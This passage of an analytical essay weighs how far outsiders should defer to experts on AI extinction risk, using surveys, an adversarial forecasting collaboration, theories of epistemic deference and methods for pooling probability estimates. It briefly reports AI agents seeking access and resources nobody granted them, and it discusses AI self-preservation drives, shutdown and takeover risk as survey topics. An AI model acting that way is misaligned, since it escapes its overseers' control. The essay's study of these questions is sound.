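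The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve dedicated work. One online critic thought that the invitations favoured one like-minded group, which represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on the subject, and that the organisers then gave attendees essays by prominent members of that group before polling them. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which essays got attention, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the essays. Another critic pointed out that researchers who worry about AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

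The criticism does not show that 25 per cent is too high for the safety community as a whole. Critics said the invitations might have missed groups including academic machine learning, but they also named MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development, who tend to be more alarmed. On average, the attendees slightly favoured spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over, while 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on the danger of people using AI to seize power.

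Shared social circles are another problem. *How to become an AI safety researcher* reports that every researcher interviewed knew of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or of the rationality community, which studies how to reason better. Most were active in at least one. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 42 per cent of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

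People who read the same essays and talk to the same friends tend to make the same mistakes. If n people make equally large errors, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then the average of their estimates is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the 59 leaders are worth about two independent judges. But ordinary AI researchers also share textbooks, conferences and habits of thought. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,321 people who answered AI Impacts' general question about extinction are worth about ten.

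Surveys of ordinary researchers also depend on who is invited. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the 2023 AI Impacts survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Its sample therefore underrepresented people who worry most about the harm AI already does.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Severin Field, who also conducted the interviews about automated AI research, emailed about 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses. Most recipients had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the project.

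About 66 per cent of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked in AI safety. These percentages are consistent with a total of 86 respondents, so probably only eight were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship.

Field asked how well people knew various ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because those aims help with almost any goal. Only 21 per cent knew this idea well or fairly well, another 16 per cent or so knew a little about it, and the remaining 63 per cent had at most heard the name. The abstract mistakenly states that only 21 per cent "had heard of" it.

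Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are six of them.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
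| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The first result, given as 78 per cent in the abstract, is the survey's best-known finding, but it is weaker support for concern about AI risk than it sounds. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate those risks. "Catastrophic" can also describe harms far short of extinction.

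Field found that people who knew less about safety ideas tended to be less concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. But the link was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation).

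The most concerned respondents did, however, know slightly less about machine learning than the others. This gives the out-of-touch objection some support, but it falls far short of showing that they didn't understand AI, since they had all either taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year.

### Whether learning the arguments causes concern

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. That may be true, but familiarity and worry would also be linked if people who were already worried went on to read about safety. The fellows are an obvious example, since they had chosen to spend months on the subject.

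Eight safety researchers can make a large difference in a survey of this size. Suppose 20 respondents knew about scalable oversight and 3 of them (15 per cent) thought we can always turn AI off. The safety researchers' average on that statement was so low that none of them can have agreed with it. If all eight were among the 20, then 3 of the other 12 (25 per cent) agreed. The gap between those 12 and the unfamiliar group would be 16 percentage points instead of 26, and changing one person's answer would move it by about 8.

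People can also know an argument without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although barely a fifth knew the term for the argument that it would. Some may have worked out the argument themselves or met it under another name.

Field's survey included an experiment on whether reading warnings makes people more concerned about AI. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned of danger: one by Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about new technologies, and a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the passages had no statistically significant effect. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because fewer than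 30 people read each passage and they read for less than five minutes.

A much longer attempt had a similar result. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were specialists. Over eight weeks in 2023, participants read background material, held video calls and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their views had hardly changed.

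| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the worried group's small shift had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after GPT-4's release.

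So people can know the arguments for AI risk very well and still reject them. The sceptics expected AI to become powerful. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would outdo people at nearly all valuable mental work by 2100 was 90 per cent, slightly above the worried group's. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments made on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise found that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and ideas of cause and effect, and less in their morals.

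People in other subjects are not much easier to persuade. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

Newcomers seem more open to persuasion. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction, then answered a host's counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Before the talk, how much people knew about the subject was not significantly linked to how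 worried they were. Field found a weak link, but everyone at the Harvard event had chosen to attend, so they are hard to compare with Field's respondents.

Soares is one of the study's two authors, and people answered straight after hearing him. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how many would have changed their minds after an equally good talk in favour of a false claim. Without that number, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for the nine who changed their minds after his talk.

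### Careers and old disappointments

In *Facing AI extinction*, the researcher David Krueger explains his colleagues' lack of worry through the field's history. By 2012 AI had been through several cycles of hype that came to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked instead on narrower problems such as driving. When people outside the field began to warn of danger, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant, though in Krueger's experience the researchers themselves often did not know the arguments.

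This habit of caution was partly reasonable. Failed promises such as Herbert Simon's had made the field look foolish, and a researcher who learned to distrust such claims would have been right for decades. The habit becomes a bias if it stops people from responding to new evidence. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, by a worried writer, describes most researchers as assuming that things will go well unless overwhelming evidence appears. Worried people can have the opposite habit of treating each impressive new model as a sign that catastrophe is near.

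Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on deep learning, gives a more personal explanation. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes how painful it was to consider that a career he had thought useful to humanity might help destroy it. He thinks people in this position tend to dismiss the thought or look for reassuring arguments. He also told TIME that people can hold inconsistent beliefs when this helps them save face or fit into a group.

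Bengio's case also shows that knowing the arguments may not be enough to change a researcher's view. He read Russell's book before it came out in 2019 and understood its case, but carried on with his research. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably be so different from current systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it. He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. At first he looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities, and he came to expect, with 90 per cent confidence, human-level AI in 5 to 20 years.

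On this account, Bengio was calm earlier because of a forecast as well as his feelings about his career, and he stopped being calm when he no longer believed the forecast. But he has since rejected his old opinion, and people who change their minds may be inclined to explain their former beliefs by psychology. Bengio allows for this, and warns people on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

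Safety researchers also have careers and self-images to protect. Someone who has spent ten years trying to prevent extinction would find it hard to conclude that the risk was negligible, because their work would lose its point and they might lose their job. Their friends may also believe the risk is serious. Anyone who discounts other researchers' reassurances because of their salaries has the same reason to discount safety researchers' warnings.

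### Pay and publicity at the AI companies

Critics of the AI companies give two opposite explanations of how financial interests bias what staff say about AI risk. One is that staff play down the danger because their income depends on building AI. The other, which Ng and LeCun favour, is that staff exaggerate it, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful to investors and because regulation could shut out smaller rivals. A critic who applies the first explanation to calm employees and the second to alarmed ones can dismiss whatever staff say.

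There is little sign that industry pay has a large effect on researchers' views in general. In the University College London survey, according to Responsible AI UK, about the same share of researchers in universities and in industry named existential risk as their greatest worry. But people in industry may have both a stronger motive to stay calm and a closer view of the newest systems, and these two effects could have cancelled out. The survey also can't isolate researchers at the few frontier companies.

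What people give up is better evidence of their sincerity than what they might gain. Most employees probably gave up very little by signing *Pacing the Frontier* alongside a chief executive and more than a thousand colleagues, while Coxon gave up a job. Employees who publicly criticise their company alone risk their income, their colleagues' goodwill and their access to the most advanced models. Silence is therefore poor evidence that employees are calm, but it is also poor evidence that they are secretly afraid, because someone with no worries would say nothing too.

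The companies' critics have interests of their own. LeCun's start-up stands to gain if investors believe language models are a dead end. Academics who can't afford to train the largest models may also like to think those models don't matter much. None of this suggests LeCun is insincere. He has argued for his approach for years and presumably founded the company because he believes in it.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun as witnesses

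Hinton and Bengio are alarmed about AI, and LeCun is not. People on both sides cite them because they helped invent the methods behind modern AI. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* asks how much their opinions should count, and begins with the example of a friend who dismissed AI risk until Hinton spoke out in May 2023.

The three men's best credential is that they backed neural networks when most of the field preferred symbolic AI, and kept working on them from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when there was little progress. That suggests good judgement about AI over a long period. However, other researchers may have been just as stubborn about methods that failed, and most people have only heard of the ones whose unpopular method won. The essay adds that the pioneers chose neural networks for their resemblance to the brain, though the networks probably work for other reasons.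 A reader replied that it made sense to copy the brain because of its abilities, and that doing so had worked.

By 2023 they were also no longer building the most advanced systems themselves, and like nearly everyone else they had failed to foresee how fast AI would advance. The essay concludes that their views on this subject deserve more weight than most people's, but that no individual's views deserve much, and that the friend should not have changed his mind so sharply.

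Being a pioneer does not settle the question, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had much the same training and disagree. LeCun was a junior researcher in Hinton's group, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. Suppose that a pioneer has a 60 per cent chance of being alarmed if the danger is real and a 40 per cent chance if it is not. Hinton and Bengio are alarmed, and each one's alarm multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. LeCun is not alarmed, which multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Together the three views multiply the odds by 1.5, the same as one alarmed pioneer would alone.

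Bengio's opinion may deserve a little more weight than these figures give it, because he reached it against his own interests and after years of believing the opposite. LeCun has also kept his opinion under pressure, as two of his closest peers and much of the public have moved the other way.

### What a biased origin shows

Explaining why someone believes something does not show that the belief is false. A fire inspector who chose the job after a childhood fire can still be right that a building's wiring is dangerous, and we can check the claim by inspecting the wiring.

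A plausible account of experts' bias can still get the direction of their errors wrong. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argued that people who are hopeful about AI progress are more likely to become AI researchers, so researchers' dates for human-level AI are probably too early, perhaps by decades. It found that researchers working on general AI gave dates about twenty years earlier than other AI researchers, though it conceded that greater expertise might explain the gap. Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can score those dates yet. But on the AI questions resolved so far in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, who expected even slower progress, did worse.

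Biases on opposite sides also partly cancel. The safety leaders' median is 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3, and the machine-learning researchers' is 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. If we ignore the differences between the questions, the midpoint of these odds (the square root of their product) is equivalent to about 12 per cent. If selection has made the leaders' odds three times too high, correcting only for that lowers the midpoint to 7 per cent. If career pressures have also made the researchers' odds three times too low, correcting for both brings it back to 12 per cent. Nobody has measured either bias, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly, but a person who looks for bias on only one side will usually end up closer to the other side's estimate.

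Selection can also, at most, make an opinion uninformative. If safety specialists would be just as worried whether or not AI was dangerous, their worry has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. Their worry would be evidence of safety only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that they would be more likely to worry if AI was safe than if it was dangerous.

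## How much should an outsider defer?

Selection and self-interest weaken experts' opinions as evidence, but an outsider still has to decide how much weight to give them. The out-of-touch objection implies that outsiders should simply find the better judges and believe them. Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever defer so completely, and on AI risk the people most likely to be better judges contradict one another.

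### Replacing one's own reasons

The strictest theory of deference comes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who adapted it from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Drivers who accept the law's authority stop at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against their hurry or the price of a ticket. Zagzebski thinks people should treat an authority on a question of fact the same way, letting the authority's belief replace their own reasons, which they still know but no longer count. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book on the theory, Baril says that even a thermometer can be an authority in this sense. Zagzebski thinks people may defer like this if they conscientiously judge that the resulting beliefs will survive their own reflection better than beliefs they work out alone.

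Raz defends the idea with an argument about track records. Suppose an expert answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an outsider answers 60 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the expert will be right on 36 of those. An outsider who always adopts the expert's answer scores 90. One who overrules the expert on a random third of the disagreements scores 80. To beat 90, the outsider would have to overrule the expert mostly on the six questions where the expert is wrong, and anyone who could recognise those would already know a lot about the subject.

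Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that this theory gives people no way to reject an authority's word when it is plainly false. If churchgoers consider their pastor an authority on morals, and the pastor tells them that women are morally inferior to men, they would have to set aside everything they know to the contrary. Someone raised among white supremacists would also be justified in believing what the group teaches, because the group's beliefs shape that person's reflection. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose word is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Some defenders of the stricter theory have made concessions. Hexsel offers a partial defence that lets people disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases.

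Many people find the claim that software could kill everyone outrageous, and on Lackey's view they can count this against a researcher who believes it. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, thinks this objection is weaker when nearly all experts agree, since scientific truths can be very counter-intuitive. AI researchers don't agree about the risk, so an outsider's sense of absurdity may carry some weight. But it shouldn't carry much, because it has been a poor guide to AI. Even superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

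Zagzebski's theory also fits probabilities badly. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that the theory fails when a person and an authority already lean the same way. Suppose an outsider and an expert both start at 10 per cent, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 30 per cent. Combining the evidence would raise the estimate to about 62 per cent, but an outsider who simply adopts the expert's estimate stays at 30.

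### Easy to identify or safe to trust

Both theories assume that people can tell who the experts are. Worsnip points out that "expert" can mean anyone the public treats as an authority. These experts are easy to identify, but some will be misinformed, biased or dishonest. The word can also mean someone with a reliable record of being right. Deferring to that person is safe, but outsiders can't check the record unless they have another way to learn the answers, in which case they hardly need the expert. The advice to defer to experts is therefore either bad or very hard to follow.

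AI risk is an unusually clear example. Prizes, professorships and senior posts make it easy to find prominent AI researchers, but nobody awards these for skill at foreseeing catastrophes. If an expert must have a reliable record of predicting catastrophes caused by AI, there are no experts, because there have been no such catastrophes to predict. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests trusting people with the public status of experts unless there are strong reasons to think them unreliable. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng would all qualify, but they disagree about AI risk, so an outsider still wouldn't know which of them to believe.

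### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests, and track records.

Novices usually can't check the technical steps of an argument, but they can check some of the others. For example, they can see that Etzioni asked the AAAI fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Goldman adds that a novice can notice when one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer in return. Etzioni never addressed the missing question in his reply to Dafoe and Russell, which counts a little against him. But Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, warns that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who is less skilled at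 debate, as often happens with climate change. People who spend weeks arguing about AI risk also tend to have answers to each other's points, so a debate between them may not help a novice choose.

Agreement is useful only if the experts who agree are at least partly independent. Suppose that an expert X believes a claim, and a second expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

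P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false).

A guru's follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with X 80 per cent of the time, whether X is right or wrong. If they agree 80 per cent of the time when X is right and 60 per cent when X is wrong, their agreement raises the odds that X is right by a third. An employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* because a chief scientist had signed it therefore adds little to the chief scientist's opinion, and a professor who repeats what LeCun says adds little to LeCun's. Levy doubts that outsiders can judge how independent scientists' opinions are, because scientists properly rely on one another all the time and only insiders know how much reliance is too much.

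Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because examiners certify that a candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder knows how to train and analyse models. No credential gives similar evidence that someone can judge whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Credentials can therefore help an outsider tell Hinton from a crank, but they can't help the outsider decide whether Hinton or LeCun is right about the risk.

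Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Among studies funded by non-profits, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Nobody has a comparison this clear for AI risk, where company staff, their rivals and safety researchers all have something to gain or lose. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is the hardest kind for a novice to detect, because the colleagues who could confirm an expert's opinion have the same bias.

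He considers track records perhaps the best evidence. Only astronomers can now say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the city can look up and see. So novices can learn that someone is often right without understanding how they do it. Some forecasts about AI can now be checked the same way, and the specialists predicted test results better than the superforecasters did. But nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, and a forecast of survival to 2100 can't be confirmed before then. Outsiders have to rely on smaller predictions that follow from the theories behind these forecasts. One is that AI systems with a goal will seek access and resources that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

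Levy's main objection is that people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts Ng will see the AI companies' warnings as marketing, while someone who trusts Hinton will suspect that Ng has a commercial reason to be calm. Each can apply the criteria in good faith and still trust the same expert as before. This is a serious problem when outsiders judge experts by their credentials, interests or agreement with other experts. It is less serious when an expert makes a mistake that anyone can check, so an outsider could give such mistakes more weight than reputations.

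### Lewis and Habryka on modesty

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor who has worked on the risk of biological catastrophes, admits that it is hard to work out whom to defer to, but thinks most people should defer much more than they do. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should pay "scarcely any attention" to which view they find most persuasive. They should believe what an idealised consensus of experts would imply, and give their own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally good judge.

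Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have heard all of each other's arguments, but Adam is 80 per cent sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40 per cent sure. A stranger who knows only this should say 60 per cent. Lewis argues that Adam should say the same, since he has no more reason than the stranger to think he is the better judge. If Adam moves back towards 80 because the leaves look convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since his 80 was already based on them. When the other person is a real expert, Lewis thinks people should move nearly all the way to the expert's view, as someone with a sundial should when they meet someone with an atomic clock.

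Lewis accepts that experts can be biased and wrong, but he thinks people who point this out should have to answer "How are you better?" An amateur economist who accuses the profession of ideological bias may well have the same bias and less knowledge. The same question applies to anyone who dismisses AI researchers as careerists or safety researchers as a clique.

When Lewis and Habryka (2018) debated modesty, Oliver Habryka accepted much of the theory but thought people would do badly if they tried to follow it. He argued that general skill at reasoning can matter more than knowledge of a subject. He thought there was a good chance he would trust a superforecaster's conclusion about whether cold fusion is possible, after a week of study, over an average physicist's opinion. He also said that when Open Philanthropy asked specialists how likely various risks were, they answered "very high"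 but could not say whether this meant 50 per cent or 70.

They also discussed a friend who reads about Iraq for a few hours and concludes that it has no chemical weapons. Lewis would give the friend's conclusion almost no weight, because so many better-informed people have studied the question. Habryka might give it a good deal of weight, because he can see how his friend reasons and has little idea how a professor of foreign relations does. Lewis replied that a friend's track record should be testable, and that he rarely saw public evidence that the people his community trusted were so much better than experts. Epoch AI's scoring of one-year forecasts now provides a little evidence of this kind on AI, but it has little bearing on catastrophe.

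Habryka also worried that people who copy one another's opinions can all make the same mistake. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they answer independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if 100 of them copy the first, that falls to 60 per cent.

Lewis's remedy is for people to keep two estimates, one "by my lights" and one that takes everyone else's views into account. They should usually report the first, so that others don't count the same opinion several times. If Beatrice moves to 60 per cent and reports only that, a third person who averages her answer with Adam's will count Adam one and a half times. Surveys of AI researchers don't separate the two estimates. Some respondents who say 5 per cent may have worked it out themselves, and others may be repeating what they think their colleagues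 believe.

### Choosing the reference group

Someone who defers to experts still has to decide which experts to defer to. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s wondering whether a bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than any existing one. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. In hindsight, the physicists were the right experts to ask, but a person had to understand something about the question to know that. Lewis concedes that choosing between groups of experts can become much like thinking about the question itself.

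*Is my view contrarian?* applies this problem to AI. Its author thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably turn out extremely badly and wanted to know whether experts agreed. The most cited AI researchers seemed more optimistic, but the author had the impression that they knew current methods well and had seldom thought much about long-term effects. People who had studied those effects knew the arguments but had no special record of predicting successfully. The author also suspected that they might expect AGI too early, because anyone who thought it was far off would be less likely to build a career on it. Even within one field, results can depend heavily on who is sampled. When people at a 2011 quantum physics conference were asked when a useful quantum computer would exist, none chose "50–100 years", but 21 per cent did at another conference two years later.

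The essay considers asking what a broad range of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. Success in business or science would be a sign of trustworthiness, because people with different opinions can recognise it. This makes it harder to count only one's friends as trustworthy, but one still has to guess what the chosen people would think. When there is no obvious group of experts, the author stops trying to decide whether a view is contrarian and remains very unsure how unusual it is.

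The answer on AI risk can depend on which group an outsider defers to, since the safety leaders' median of 25 per cent is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Someone who looks at the estimates first can nearly always find a respectable reason to prefer the group they agree with, which Lewis calls gerrymandering. One precaution is to choose the group before looking at the estimates. Lewis suggests another, in which outsiders work out for themselves which smaller questions matter and then defer on each separately. For example, machine-learning researchers may be the best people to ask whether AI will soon do AI research, while computer security specialists may know more about whether a company could contain a hostile system.

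Englander, a doctoral student who was researching how to estimate these risks, describes what would count as a reason to trust one set of experts more than another. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, Englander's own estimate of the chance that human-level AI would cause a catastrophe runs from 0.1 to 95 per cent. These are the main things that would change it:

- An expert has clearly considered the arguments against their own position, especially if they disagree with their close associates. Another MIRI researcher who agrees with Yudkowsky would add little.
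- There is evidence that one group is more biased on a particular question, has overlooked an argument, or has no expertise on that question at all.
- Experts on one side concede an important point to the other.
- Someone with a direct argument about AI can also explain why the experts who disagree have not taken it into account.

Concessions seem the most useful of these, because outsiders can spot them without judging anyone's character. For example, the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project agreed that AI would probably become very powerful, so an outsider who defers to them about extinction should accept that too. Likewise, people who cite Hubinger's estimate of the danger should also accept his view that current risks are low.

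The test of whether experts have considered the arguments is harder to apply fairly. An expert who rejects an argument without much discussion may not have understood it, or may have seen quickly that it was bad. People tend to choose between these explanations based on whether they like the argument.

### When no group is clearly best

Outsiders who find no clear experts may conclude that they can trust their own judgement. Worsnip reports a strong reply from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argues that if experts who have spent years on a question can't agree, it must be very hard, and a person with less knowledge is even less likely to get it right. *disciplined iconoclasm* compares this to the stock market, which is wrong all the time, though very few people can find its mistakes before other traders do without making worse mistakes themselves.

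Huemer concludes that ordinary people should suspend judgement when experts are widely divided. They can do that on a question such as whether mathematical objects exist, but a government has to decide whether to fund safety research or regulate AI companies, and doing nothing is also a decision. Someone who suspends judgement can't be confident either that AI will cause a catastrophe or that it won't. The lack of clear experts is therefore a reason to take several groups' estimates seriously.

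Some people also have reason to keep thinking for themselves, because if everyone deferred, nobody would find new evidence or correct the experts' mistakes. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues publicly for his own theories but says that a dictator who held them should still carry out the policy that most economists favour. Likewise, an AI researcher could pursue an unusual theory about why AI is or isn't dangerous and still tell a government that most colleagues disagree.

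### Pooling three estimates

Suppose an outsider gives equal weight to machine-learning researchers (5 per cent), safety leaders (25 per cent) and superforecasters (0.38 per cent). The plain average is about 10.1 per cent. This is the right answer if one group has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that group.

The outsider could also convert each estimate to odds, multiply the three together and take the cube root:

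(1/19 × 1/3 × 0.0038/0.9962)^(1/3) ≈ 0.041.

Odds of 0.041 to 1 are a probability of about 3.9 per cent. This method, the geometric mean of odds, suits cases where the groups have seen much the same evidence and each has misjudged the odds by some factor. Another advantage is that when new evidence doubles every group's odds, the pooled odds double too, whereas the odds implied by the plain average rise by a factor of only about 1.8.

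The two methods respond to different parts of the disagreement.

| Researchers, safety leaders, superforecasters | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 25%, 0.38% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| 5%, 50%, 0.38% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| 5%, 25%, 0.038% | 10.0% | 1.8% |

The highest estimate largely determines the plain average. Cutting the superforecasters' risk estimate to a tenth hardly changes that average, but more than halves the geometric mean. If one group's estimate were exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero regardless of the others. An outsider should choose a method before seeing which result it gives, and should be suspicious of any plan that makes sense if the risk is 10 per cent but not if it is 4 per cent.

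These three figures answer different questions, which explains part of the apparent disagreement and means that neither result estimates the probability of a single event. The researchers were asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, with no end date. The safety leaders' figure covers extinction or disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war and disease. The superforecasters' figure covers only extinction caused by AI by 2100, so it leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. The safety leaders' estimate of AI risk alone should therefore be no higher than 25 per cent, and a superforecasters' estimate that included disempowerment should be no lower than 0.38 per cent. If the comparable figures were 20 per cent for the safety leaders and 1 per cent for the superforecasters, the plain average would be 8.7 per cent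 and the geometric mean of odds would give 4.9 per cent.

### A probability is not a decision

Deferring to people about how likely something is doesn't require deferring to them about what to do. Worsnip observes that an economist may know which policies would raise national income without special authority on whether income matters more than equality. Similarly, an AI researcher may have a useful opinion about the chance of a catastrophe, but is no better than anyone else at deciding how much society should give up to reduce it.

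Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent but isn't worried, because they think things will most likely go well. Suppose also that a $10 billion research programme would reduce the risk from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent. With about 8 billion people alive, the programme would prevent 8 million deaths in expectation, at a cost of $1,250 each. An outsider who accepts the researcher's estimate therefore has a strong reason to support the programme. The researcher's lack of worry doesn't weaken that reason, just as homeowners who don't expect a fire still have reason to buy insurance.

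The programme could be worthwhile even on the superforecasters' estimate. If the risk were 0.38 per cent and the programme reduced it by the same proportion, a fiftieth, it would prevent about 608,000 deaths in expectation, at roughly $16,400 each. The assumed reduction matters as much as the probability, and it may be far too generous. If the research achieved nothing, even a 25 per cent risk would not justify the cost.

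An unworried researcher may therefore be making several different claims, and an outsider has reason to defer on only some of them.

| What the researcher might mean | What an outsider can take from it |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe is very unlikely | Some evidence about the probability, though nobody has a record of success at such forecasts |
| Useful safety research is not yet possible | Better evidence, since researchers know which technical problems people can work on |
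| The money would do more good elsewhere | Evidence about the technical alternatives, but not about how to value human survival |
| I don't lose sleep over it | Almost nothing |

The same distinction applies to people who are alarmed. A safety researcher who puts the risk at 25 per cent has not shown that a ban on superintelligence would reduce it. A ban's effect depends on whether other countries would comply and whether anyone could enforce it, which are questions for people who study governments and treaties.

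### The same rule in 2016 and 2026

People on both sides appeal to AI researchers when it suits them. They can test whether they are really deferring by asking whether they would have deferred as much when researchers' most visible opinions favoured the other side.

| Whom to follow | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The most eminent researchers | Nearly all AAAI fellows who replied thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come | Divided, with Hinton and Bengio alarmed and LeCun not |
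| People who build the leading systems | Ng, then at Baidu, had compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars | Over 1,100 company staff have signed a warning, though nobody knows what share agree |
| The median answer in a broad survey | 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome | Still 5% in 2023, the latest published result |

Sceptics who relied on Ng's "those of us shipping AI technology" in 2015 can't now dismiss such people for working at AI companies, since Ng did too. Worried people are also inconsistent if they discounted the AAAI poll on the ground that skill at building AI brings no skill at forecasting, but now treat a list of signatures from AI builders as proof of danger. The median of a broad survey has been a much steadier guide than the opinions of famous people.

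Anyone who would count AI researchers' alarm as evidence of danger must count their calm as evidence of safety, though not necessarily as equally strong evidence. Suppose an outsider puts the danger at 10 per cent, thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that most researchers will become alarmed, and would move to 20 per cent if they did. The outsider must then move down to about 5.7 per cent if the researchers stay calm, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 10 per cent.

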